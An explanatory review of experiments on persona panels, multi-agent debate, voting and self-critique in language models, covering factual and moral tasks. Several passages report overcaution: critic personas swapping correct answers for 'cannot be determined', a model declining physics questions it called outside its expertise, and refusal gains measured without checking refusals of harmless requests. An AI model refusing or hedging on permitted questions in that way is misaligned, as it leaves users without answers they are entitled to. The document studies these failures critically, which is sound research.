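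Allocating seats may be the most practical difficulty for a panel of personas. If every persona has one vote, adding a second utilitarian doubles that theory's votes, whereas dividing utilitarianism into ten varieties in the parliament changes nothing, because the varieties split the same number of delegates. A developer who sets up one utilitarian, one Kantian and one priest gives each a third of the seats, probably without asking how credible each view is. Software that implements a parliament needs someone to supply those credences.

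## Experiments on factual questions: personas and debate against repeated sampling

Factual questions have an answer key, so researchers can check whether a panel of voices is right more often than a vote over independent answers. The first experiments, in 2023, seemed to favor the panel, but a single voice did not get the same number of attempts.

### Early gains

Wang and colleagues tested Solo Performance Prompting, in which the model writes out a panel discussion within one response, on three tasks. In the first, the model had to write a story that included the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and its score was the share of correct answers in the story. The second was a version of the word game Codenames. The model gave a hint for a set of target words and then, in a second role, guessed the words from the hint. The third consisted of 200 logic puzzles about who lives in which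 house.

| Method (GPT-4, scores in %) | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Self-Refine | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

With GPT-4, the panel scored highest on every task. Two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, did not benefit. Llama 2 often listed the participants and then stopped, as if a user were supposed to supply the discussion. GPT-4 also did worse when the prompt fixed the participants as "AI Assistant" and "Expert" than when it picked its own, such as "Film Expert" for a question about a film.

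None of the conditions sampled several answers and took a vote. On the logic puzzles, the panel scored 2.5 points higher than step-by-step reasoning, a difference of about five puzzles, and a vote might well have closed that gap. The panel's prompt also contained two worked examples that the plain question lacked. The trivia result is harder to attribute to extra text, because step-by-step reasoning also produces extra text and it lowered the score. But the steps were mostly a plan for the story, whereas the panel began by recalling facts. A prompt that asked for the relevant facts first, without any personas, would have been a fairer comparison.

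Du and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, reported that copies of GPT-3.5 gave better answers when they debated. They compared debate with a majority vote over three answers, though not on the factual tasks. Three debating copies produce six answers even if each revises only once, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from exchanging arguments and how much from the extra attempts. Telling the copies to take on the personas of a professor, a doctor and a mathematician also raised accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 71.1% to 74.2%.

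### Twenty-three models at a matched budget

In 2026, Ferreira and colleagues ran the missing comparison, with more than 5,500 runs of 23 openly available models from eleven developers. The models range from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four sets: arithmetic expressions, grade-school word problems, MMLU, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. Each model also wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and three judge models checked their claims against reference articles.

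| Task (average accuracy in %) | One answer | Debate, three copies | Vote over nine answers | Debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Word problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Mean of these four | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| Biographies (correct share of checkable claims) | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 | 51.8 |

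Debate and a vote over nine independent answers each beat a single answer by four points on average. Among the four question sets, the difference between the two methods was larger than chance would explain only on CommonsenseQA, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. The vote also had a large lead on biographies, partly because the scoring pools the claims from all nine drafts, which reduces the effect of a bad draft.

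Debate with personas scored 1.5 points higher than a single answer but 2.5 points lower than debate among neutral copies. Comparing it only with a single answer would have suggested that a panel of personas helps.

During the debates, copies replaced a wrong answer with a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer with a wrong one in 4.0%, a larger improvement than the martingale model of debate would predict. Nearly all of the improvement came early. In a test with ten teams of mixed models, mean accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after the first, and further rounds added almost nothing. However, taking a vote over the same number of answers worked at least as well as debate.

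Technical faults can also produce differences of two or three points. In the first version of the comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points. Ferreira and colleagues then noticed that some transcripts were too long for the models to take in, so the models returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. When the models could take in more text, the gap shrank to 0.06 points. A second fault favored debate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, debate seemed to lead by 3.2 points, but a limit on output length had cut off more of the independent answers than of the debaters' answers. After the researchers raised the limit, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%. Few other studies report checking for either fault.

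The same project tested debate among different models, whose errors should overlap less than those of copies of one model. Teams of three scored 88.4% when they debated and 89.4% when they voted on their answers without debating. On some knowledge tasks, teams of weak or middling models beat their best member by ten points or more, but the gain was slightly larger with voting than with debate.

### The diversity ladder

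The personas might have failed because they were too different to build on one another's arguments. To test this, Ferreira and colleagues chose eleven teams of three for each model from the 19,600 possible with the 50 personas they had written. They ordered the teams from the most alike to the most varied.

They measured how varied a team's personas were using each model's internal representations of them. A model represents a sentence such as "You are a Zen master" as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a direction in space. The similarity of two personas is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A team's score is the determinant of the table of these similarities, which measures how much space the three directions span. If every pair has the same similarity s, the determinant is (1 − s)²(1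 + 2s), which is 1 when s is 0, 0.5 when s is 0.5, and 0.028 when s is 0.9.

Step 0 of the ladder is the lowest-scoring team, step 10 is the highest-scoring team, and the steps in between are spread evenly through the ranking. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a debate among copies without personas.

| Task | Three near-identical personas (step 0) | Three most varied personas (step 10) |
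|---|---|---|
| Word problems | −4.3 | −2.7 |
| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Biographies | −7.1 | −3.8 |

Near-identical personas hurt performance the most, so the main cause cannot be that the personas fail to understand one another. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that playing any character at all makes a model perform worse, which they call a "persona tax", and that using varied personas recovers part of the loss. The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the recovery, which was clearly beyond chance only on MMLU.

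They explain the recovery by arguing that similar personas push every copy towards the same mistakes, which a vote can't remove, while varied personas make different mistakes. This fits the theory of shared errors, but if the mistakes had become more independent, one would expect more disagreement, and they didn't find it. In the first round, copies with varied personas disagreed no more often than copies with near-identical ones; the average correlation between a team's step on the ladder and its disagreement was −0.01. The ladder seems to have varied the descriptions without varying the answers much, so it is still unclear how a team would do if its personas really reached different conclusions.

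Some models also changed much more than the average. With the most varied personas, Ministral 3 8B fell from 96% to 54% on arithmetic, while Phi-4 rose from 66% to 93%. Neither change can have much to do with the personas' perspectives, since the task is arithmetic.

### Sober experts in larger models

These results may not apply to a panel of ethical advisers, because the models were small and the personas were bizarre, including a pirate captain, an infant who cannot yet talk, and a Zen master who communicates in koans. The list also included a Kantian and a "utilitarian extremist", but they had to answer trivia and do arithmetic. Ferreira and colleagues had written another 50 personas in a sober professional style, such as a "meticulous analyst", but used them only for early calibration. A frontier model playing a hospital lawyer and a chaplain might do better.

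The objection about size has some support. The persona tax tended to be smaller for more capable models, with a rank correlation of 0.46. In the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, the most varied personas beat the nine-answer vote by four points on MMLU and two on CommonsenseQA. But those gains amount to six questions out of 200, and the same model's personas scored lower than the vote by two points on word problems and ten on biographies.

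*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested personas in six commercial models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts described the model as a "world-class expert" in a field, and others as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese.

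On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, no expert persona reliably improved any model, even when its field matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, expert personas produced no significant gains in five of the six models, and nine comparisons showed a significant loss. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert personas, including by 8.9 points with the engineer. The researchers treat this as a quirk of that model, since its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no such gains. Gemini 2.5 Flash did gain 9.8 points on GPQA Diamond when it played a young child, which the persona's knowledge can't explain.

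Ignorant personas had a more predictable effect. The toddler persona lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. A persona can evidently make a model hold back what it knows. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of its 25 attempts, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. In a panel, a persona that refuses in this way would contribute no answer.

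Personas can still improve other qualities of an answer while making it less accurate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) gave expert personas to six models, mostly of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In their main comparison on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona description and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest, but did not directly test, that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts.

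Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 68.4% to 46.3% with a matching expert persona, and in the social sciences it scored 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so lost knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The model may have answered in a form that the scoring program could not read.

On open-ended tasks, which a judge model scored from 1 to 10, long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories. The largest gains were 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering, while coding fell by 0.65. In one task, the model drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. The draft written without a persona scored 7. The "writing expert" draft, which had a subject line, a politer tone and a numbered list of points to comment on, scored 9. Such gains depend on the model. Mistral 7B's overall score across the eight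 categories fell from 8.74 to 7.16 with expert personas.

A persona described as a safety monitor had the clearest effect. It raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on JailbreakBench, a collection of attempts to get around a model's safety training. That is a useful change, but the measure covers only harmful requests, so it would not show whether the monitor also refused harmless ones. The Gemini model that refused to discuss physics shows that this can happen.

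Hu, Rostami and Thomason then built a system called PRISM that uses a persona only where it helps. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and judges which answer is better. PRISM then trains a small add-on to imitate the winning persona answers, and a switch that controls when the add-on runs. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of the safety tests. The model's MMLU score stayed at 71.7%, and its overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 when it always used the matching expert persona.

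So larger models and sober personas seem to reduce the harm to accuracy without producing a reliable gain. This answers only part of the objection, because both persona studies used one persona at a time. The early experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had sober personas discuss the questions and reported gains, but did not compare the results with a vote over an equal number of answers. Fully answering the objection would require making that comparison for a debate among sober personas in a frontier model, which none of these studies has done.

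### Revising alone

A vote over independent answers is a strong baseline, but it does not let the model reconsider. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with two conditions that do. In one, each copy of the model revised its answer alone, and in the other, their control, copies read reasoning about unrelated problems. In each condition, ten copies answered, revised twice and then voted. The researchers tested three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of questions, one of word problems with unusually large numbers and the other of exam questions in hard subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

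| Questions and model (accuracy in %) | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| Word problems, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| Word problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| Exam questions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| Exam questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
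| Exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Copies that revised alone did better than debaters in all six comparisons, and the debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On word problems, Qwen copies did better even after reading about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' responses, although Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated texts may have contained useful arithmetic methods.

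On the word problems, at least one of Qwen's ten first answers was right in only 39.7% of cases, so no vote or other way of choosing among them could have reached the 61.0% that the copies achieved by revising alone. Revision may have helped because the prompt had asked for first answers of no more than four lines. A single copy given ten times as much room to write and check its work did about as well as the debate or better. On the exam questions, Qwen scored six points higher this way than in the debate.

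Ministral's collapse on the word problems is the most striking result in the table but also the least trustworthy, because each answer was limited to 350 tokens. In a trial on the exam questions, the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers unreadable, because the model ran out of tokens while responding to its peers. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for the exam questions but kept it at 350 for the word problems, so some of the answers that debate seemed to get wrong may only have been cut off. They also treat three runs on the same question as three separate questions, which makes their error margins somewhat too narrow.

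The remaining results still lead to the same conclusion, and they are less favorable to debate than the tie that Ferreira and colleagues found. Differences in setup could explain the gap. Ferreira's debates used three copies that read one another's full responses, while these used ten copies that each read shortened responses from the other nine. Reading more but shorter responses may increase the pressure to agree without adding much evidence. In a preliminary test, a larger model, Qwen 2.5 32B, followed the majority even more often than the small models did.

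### When debate is worth starting

Even if debate has no advantage on average, it might help on particular questions. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, looked for a way to tell which ones without much computation. They tested three methods with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B: one answer, a vote over three answers, and a debate between two copies of the model with a moderator. Each method could generate at most 960 tokens per question. The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, but they also used the grade-school word problems.

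| Questions and model (accuracy in %) | One answer | Vote over three | Debate | Any of the three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama | 39.7 | 40.3 | 43.7 | 57.7 |
| MuSiQue, Ministral | 48.3 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 62.7 |
| Word problems, Llama | 81.3 | 83.3 | 60.7 | 90.7 |
| Word problems, Ministral | 90.7 | 74.7 | 79.3 | 95.3 |

Debate was the best method only for Llama on MuSiQue. In that case, the typical debate generated 518 tokens and the typical vote 26, although both had the same maximum.

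The last column gives the score of an imaginary selector that always picks a method that answers correctly, if there is one. On MuSiQue, it would beat the best single method by about 14 points. This figure probably overstates what a real selector could gain, because some of the successes are luck. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, three independent runs of the same method will include at least one right answer seven times out of eight. Comparing the three methods with three runs of one method would have shown how much of the 14 points comes from differences between the methods.

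A natural rule is to hold a debate when the independent answers disagree. For Llama on MuSiQue, the outcomes were as follows.

| The three votes | Questions | Debate corrected a wrong vote | Debate spoiled a right vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate rarely turned a right verdict wrong, because the verdict before debate was seldom right. The pattern was weaker for Ministral, where debate corrected 14 verdicts in this group and made nine wrong. Starting a debate only in these cases raised accuracy over each model's best single method, from 43.7% to 45.0% for Llama and from 49.0% to 50.7% for Ministral. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

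The rule misses most of the questions on which debate would help. Of Llama's 47 corrections, 31 (66%) came when at least two of the three answers agreed, including 17 when all three agreed. The paper's abstract wrongly gives the 66% figure for unanimous votes alone. This result illustrates the worry about starting a discussion only when a model is unsure.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi also showed Llama each of its 127 unanimous answers, asked for one reason why the answer might be wrong, and then asked whether to change or keep it. Llama changed all 127, including the 66 that were right. The researchers can't tell whether it changed its answers because they were challenged or merely followed the format of the prompt, which led from a reason for doubt to a decision. Either way, because Llama changed every answer, the test couldn't identify which ones needed a debate.

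### From facts to values

All these tests measure how well a procedure reaches answers the researchers already have. Moral advice also involves factual questions. For example, the nurse's decision depends partly on whether the hospital labels its bottles in a way that could lead the colleague to repeat the error, and on whether the law requires the nurse to report it. If playing a character makes a model worse at recalling such facts, its advice will be worse, however well it weighs them.

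Weighing moral considerations is a different task from answering factual questions. Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that a doctor and a lawyer should name the same capital of the UK: "The role shouldn't matter." In the nurse's case, a lawyer and a chaplain could reasonably give different weight to the hospital's rules and to the colleague's livelihood. When two personas disagree on a factual test, at least one is wrong, but on a moral question their disagreement may be the reason for consulting both. Ferreira and colleagues allow that tasks which value novelty or synthesis might reward diversity differently.

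## Experiments on self-critique: one voice answers and another judges it

In self-critique, the model raises objections to its own draft instead of getting them from other copies, as it would in a debate. The developer's code can repeat the cycle of draft, critique and revision a fixed number of times or until the critic has no more objections. In the experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna, copies that revised alone scored higher than copies that debated, but the tasks were word problems and exam questions, and no separate persona reviewed the answers.

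### Where the criticism comes from

A critique helps only if the critic notices something the writer missed. If the critic sees only the question and the draft that told the nurse to stay silent, it has no new information, and any fault it finds is one the model could have avoided the first time. Outside feedback, such as the hospital's reporting policy or an ethicist's comment, gives the critic more information. Written principles add no facts about the case, but a principle such as "consider people who are absent from the conversation" can direct the critic's attention to the next patient.

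Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) can operate without any new information. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, it made GPT-4 much worse at Codenames. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers to harmful requests using a list of written principles, and the developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Because the criticism happens during training, the finished model can answer in a single voice. The goal was to make a chatbot less harmful, which is narrower than good judgment in a dilemma.

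In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models often fail to improve on reasoning tasks when they revise their answers without outside feedback, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) summarizes.

Revision can look more effective than it is if researchers use the answer key to decide when to stop. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and revision then corrects ten wrong answers but makes ten right ones wrong. The score stays at 70. But if the program stops revising as soon as an answer matches the key, it leaves all the right answers unchanged, and the score rises to 80. Later studies, such as *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), fix the number of rounds in advance, as Huang and colleagues did.

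Newer work suggests that more capable models and longer critiques don't necessarily make self-correction more reliable. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper attributes this to strong models making fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models, including reasoning models, eventually became less accurate as their self-correction got longer. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) describes feedback without structured or verified guidance as unreliable for fixing deeper reasoning errors.

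There is still a reason to give the critic its own persona. Tsui (2025) found that models often miss errors in their own text that they catch in text from elsewhere. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), Tsui traced this failure to a shortage of self-corrections in the training examples, and found that adding the word "Wait" could restore the ability. If models miss these errors because they treat the draft as their own, a change of role might also help.

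### An evaluator with a theory

*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning* (Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues, 2025) tested a change of role within a single response. The model first acts as a helpful assistant, thinking about the question and writing a tentative answer. It then acts as an evaluator, examining that answer and writing the final one.

The evaluator had three versions. The legal one had seven tools, including precedent and standards of evidence. The ethical one had eight, including Kantian duties, utilitarian calculation and care ethics. The psychological one was prompted to be skeptical and also had eight tools, including checks for cognitive bias and ways to express uncertainty. The control condition was plain reflection, in which the model went through the same steps without any theory.

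The researchers tested six models: DeepSeek-V3, two versions of Llama 4, two of Gemma 3, and GPT-4o mini. One test was TruthfulQA, 817 multiple-choice questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The other used 1,100 questions from BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about traits such as age, religion and nationality. Each BBQ question offers a stereotypical answer, an answer that goes against the stereotype, and "cannot be determined". The last option is right when the text doesn't contain enough information, but for some questions the text does give the answer.

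The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the tentative answer to the final answer. The averages weight all six models equally.

| Evaluator | TruthfulQA, six-model average | BBQ, six-model average | TruthfulQA, Gemma 3 27B | BBQ, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | +3.3 | −1.5 | +6.1 | −6.1 |
| Legal | +2.4 | +0.7 | +3.9 | −0.4 |
| Ethical | +1.7 | +0.6 | +4.2 | −0.8 |
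| Plain reflection | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

The main results in the paper's abstract are a gain of 6.12% in truthfulness and a loss of 6.10% on bias questions. These were the largest gain and loss among the 24 combinations of model and evaluator, and both came from the psychological evaluator in Gemma 3 27B. The typical effect was much smaller. The ethical evaluator, which matters most for moral advice, helped a little on TruthfulQA, but on BBQ it did no better than plain reflection. Neither test requires the model to give a verdict on a dilemma.

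The loss on BBQ came from overcorrection, in which a critic replaces a well-supported answer with an overly cautious one. With the psychological evaluator, Gemma 3 27B corrected 59 answers but changed 126 right answers to wrong ones. In 180 of these 185 cases, the new answer was "cannot be determined". With plain reflection, the same model corrected two answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

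One BBQ question describes a neighbor who has low vision, is unemployed and stays at home, and another who wears glasses and works as an engineer for a large tech company. Asked which neighbor works as a developer, the model first chose the engineer. The evaluator objected that engineers are not necessarily developers and that the draft had relied on a mental shortcut, so the model switched to "cannot be determined". The objection is literally true, but the other neighbor has no job, so the text supports the first answer well enough. An evaluator could similarly object in the nurse's case that nobody can be certain the error will recur, and replace useful advice with "it depends".

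Skepticism helped more on TruthfulQA, where the tempting answer is often false. The psychological evaluator corrected 75 of Gemma 3 27B's answers and made 25 correct ones wrong. But the paper's example of a successful correction is a mistake. The question was which US president was the most recent not to have been selected as *Time* magazine's Person of the Year, and the draft named Gerald Ford. The evaluator changed the answer to Donald Trump on the grounds that Ford had received the title in 1974. *Time* chose Trump in 2016 and never chose Ford, so the draft was right. The evaluator still produced a net gain of 50 correct answers, but the example shows that a critic without outside information can invent evidence for a correction.

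The design also makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the critique, because the model received the evaluator's theory before it wrote its tentative answer. On TruthfulQA, tentative answers averaged 72.1% when the prompt contained the psychological theory and 69.4% when it contained none, and all six models scored higher with the theory. Final answers averaged 75.4% with the theory and 70.3% without one, so about half of the final gap existed before the evaluator had judged anything. Li-Chen and colleagues also had no condition in which the model answered in its ordinary voice, and none in which it used the same number of tokens on a vote.

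The evaluators were more consistently useful against hostile prompts. In every model, the final answers complied with fewer harmful requests than the tentative ones, and evaluators with a theory produced safer final answers than plain reflection did. Part of the apparent improvement occurred because some theory prompts made the tentative answers more compliant. Like the test of the safety-monitor persona, this test contained only harmful requests, so it couldn't detect excessive refusals.

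### Telling a model to be unbiased

Much of the research on moral self-correction uses an even simpler procedure that doesn't require the model to write a critique. Ganguli and colleagues (2023) instructed models to give unbiased answers and avoid stereotypes, and found that this worked in models with at least 22 billion parameters. Later researchers got it to work in much smaller ones.

In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) at Michigan State University examined what such an instruction changes inside a model. They repeated instructions of this kind to Mistral 7B over several rounds. On multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the model stopped improving after the first round. When it had to continue a text without toxic language, its output kept improving for several rounds.

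The researchers then treated the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as they process a text, as directions in space, as in the diversity ladder. To find a direction for toxicity, they trained a simple classifier to tell toxic online comments from harmless ones and used its weights as the direction. For stereotypes, they used the hidden states that the model produced when given biased statements, such as "The nurse notified the patient that her shift would be ending in an hour", which counts as biased because it assumes that the nurse is a woman. They then used the angle between a hidden state and one of these directions to measure how immoral the model's internal representation was.

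By this measure, the instruction changed little. On the toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 2 with lower being better, values in the later layers ranged from about 0.98 to 1.03. The outputs also suggested that the model hadn't detected the problem. In 87% of 300 sampled texts, it tended to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless sentences after it. In one text, a US soccer player called the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". The revision kept the insult and added that many people had found it toxic and that the player had since apologized. Liu, Mao and colleagues concluded that this kind of self-correction is superficial.

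That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a shift of 0.05 may not be small. A value of 1 on the scale means that two directions are at right angles, and nearly all directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to right angles with one another. A more serious problem is that when the researchers put the correct answer into the instruction, the model got every question right, yet its hidden states still resembled the biased statements. The measure may partly reflect what a question is about, since a model can hardly process a question about a stereotype without representing the stereotype.

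Even if the model's internal states change little, the answer may be better for the person who receives it. If a chatbot stops guessing that the older of two suspects is the confused one, that suspect benefits regardless of the hidden states. Anyone can see from the output that the soccer text is a poor revision, because it is longer, keeps the insult and adds an apology that wasn't in the original. Internal measurements are more useful for predicting how a model will behave elsewhere. A model that follows an instruction about stereotypes without detecting the stereotype may do no better when the user forgets to mention bias, or when the instruction doesn't cover the kind of unfairness involved.

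The researchers used only BBQ questions in which the text leaves the answer open, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score 100%. The tests therefore can't detect the overcorrection that Li-Chen and colleagues found when they included questions with enough evidence to answer.

### Is the ability innate, and why does it level off?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* that a model that can really correct itself should be able to tell its better answers from its worse ones. In a later revision, they tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including a reasoning model.

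The outputs improved greatly, but the right answer to the questions was again always "unknown". On questions about age, Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 87.0% with a general instruction and to 98.8% with written feedback from another model, DeepSeek. Asking Mistral to reason in writing first, without feedback, worked just as well, at 99.3%. Combining feedback with written reasoning often did not improve accuracy further, and when the two conflicted, Mistral's answers tended to match its own reasoning.

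The researchers then asked the models which group a BBQ question stereotyped. For four of the six kinds of bias they examined in Mistral, the self-correction dialogue made the model worse at identifying the group. They also showed the model two of its own continuations of a text and asked which was less toxic. It answered correctly less often than self-correction had reduced toxicity.

This is reasonable evidence that a model can improve an answer without being able to explain what was wrong with it. The comparison for toxicity is less convincing, because two continuations from the same dialogue can be almost equally toxic, which makes choosing between them harder than revising. The tests also don't show whether the ability is innate, which in the paper means acquired in pretraining, the first stage of training. Testing that would require comparing the same model at different stages.

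Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tried to explain why repeated correction stops changing the answer. They had first proposed the explanation in 2024. In their account, the instruction activates a moral "concept" in the model, such as fairness, which makes the model less uncertain, and its answers then settle down. They write the probability of an answer as a sum over two concepts, one moral and one immoral:

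P(answer) = P(answer | moral) × P(moral) + P(answer | immoral) × P(immoral)

Suppose a model gives the fair answer 90% of the time when the moral concept is active and 30% of the time when the immoral one is. If both concepts are equally likely, it gives the fair answer 60% of the time. An instruction that raises the probability of the moral concept to 0.9 increases this to 84%, and a second that raises it to 0.95 adds only three more points. Repeating the instruction can't raise the rate above 90%, because the model fails to give the fair answer 10% of the time even when the moral concept is active.

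The experiments used Zephyr 7B, a relative of Mistral, for the text tasks. The toxicity of its output leveled off after about six rounds on average. Uncertainty also fell from round to round. The researchers measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions, and from how much the meaning varied between sampled answers for longer texts. A simple statistical model used the change in hidden states between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty had fallen, and it was right in 83% of cases. This fits the account but doesn't establish the cause, since both hidden states and uncertainty change as the dialogue goes on.

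Convergence also doesn't show that the final answer is good. When the researchers gave the model immoral instructions, its hidden states still settled, but at a more toxic level than without any instruction. A single immoral instruction in the middle of a moral dialogue shifted them immediately. When a critic has no further changes to suggest, its instructions may simply have had all the effect they can.

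### Self-critique on moral verdicts

The tests described so far concern facts, stereotypes and toxic language. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of prompting a model for moral verdicts, including a self-critique loop and a single persona. It tested four models from 2025, of which only Gemini 2.5 Pro is a dedicated reasoning model. In the ETHICS dataset, the model judges whether the behavior in a short, usually clear-cut story is acceptable. In Scruples, it reads conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and tries to match the voters' verdict, with five possible answers.

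| Model (accuracy in %) | ETHICS, direct answer | ETHICS, one persona | ETHICS, self-critique | Scruples, direct answer | Scruples, one persona | Scruples, self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6 | 93.5 | 89.9 | 50.3 | 59.6 | 49.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7 | 92.7 | 72.7 | 54.6 | 60.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 92.3 | 78.9 | 34.8 | 45.6 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 73.6 | 49.3 | 57.2 | 44.0 |

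Self-critique did worse than a direct answer in seven of the eight comparisons, even though it used roughly 18 to 29 times as many tokens on ETHICS. The exception was Gemini on Scruples, where a single persona without critique did better still. A single persona raised agreement with the Reddit voters by 6 to 11 points in all four models but made almost no difference on ETHICS.

Some of the losses look like overcorrection. A critic that has to look for something wrong may find fault with acceptable behavior. In one pair of stories, the researchers changed "put shampoo in her coffee" to "put sugar in her coffee". The persona prompt led to the correct verdict that the behavior in the edited story was acceptable, but the self-critique prompt did not.

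The size of the losses is uncertain. To save money, Thomas and colleagues ran self-critique on only 50 to 100 ETHICS stories per model, compared with 850 to 1,700 for the cheaper prompts. With 100 stories, the margin of error for GPT-4.1 is about six points, larger than its loss, but the other models' drops of 14 to 21 points are too large to dismiss as chance. Some of the errors may also have come from the program that extracted the verdict from each response, because verdicts are harder to find in long responses. The researchers tested only one generic version of self-critique and say that a checklist or an outside verifier might work better.

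In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind trained a model on its own judgments. They started from the idea that a model that argues better should also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that each one forced a choice between two duties. A small reasoning model, Gemma 4 E4B, played a philosophical scholar and wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments, in both orders, and the training rewarded the arguments it judged better.

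The judge's choices matched human ratings fairly well. On a separate set of arguments, it picked the one people had rated higher in 78.5% of the pairs on which it reached a stable preference, and in 93.3% where the human preference was strongest. The training also made the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas less sensitive to the order of the options. Reversing the order changed the verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%.

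But its moral judgment did not improve. Given each side's account of the same conflict, the model still sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted a questionable premise in the user's account slightly more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its style changed most. It wrote "must" and "should" more often and used fewer words such as "because" and "though". If the nurse told such a model that the mistake was harmless, it might give firmer advice without questioning whether the next mistake would be harmless too.

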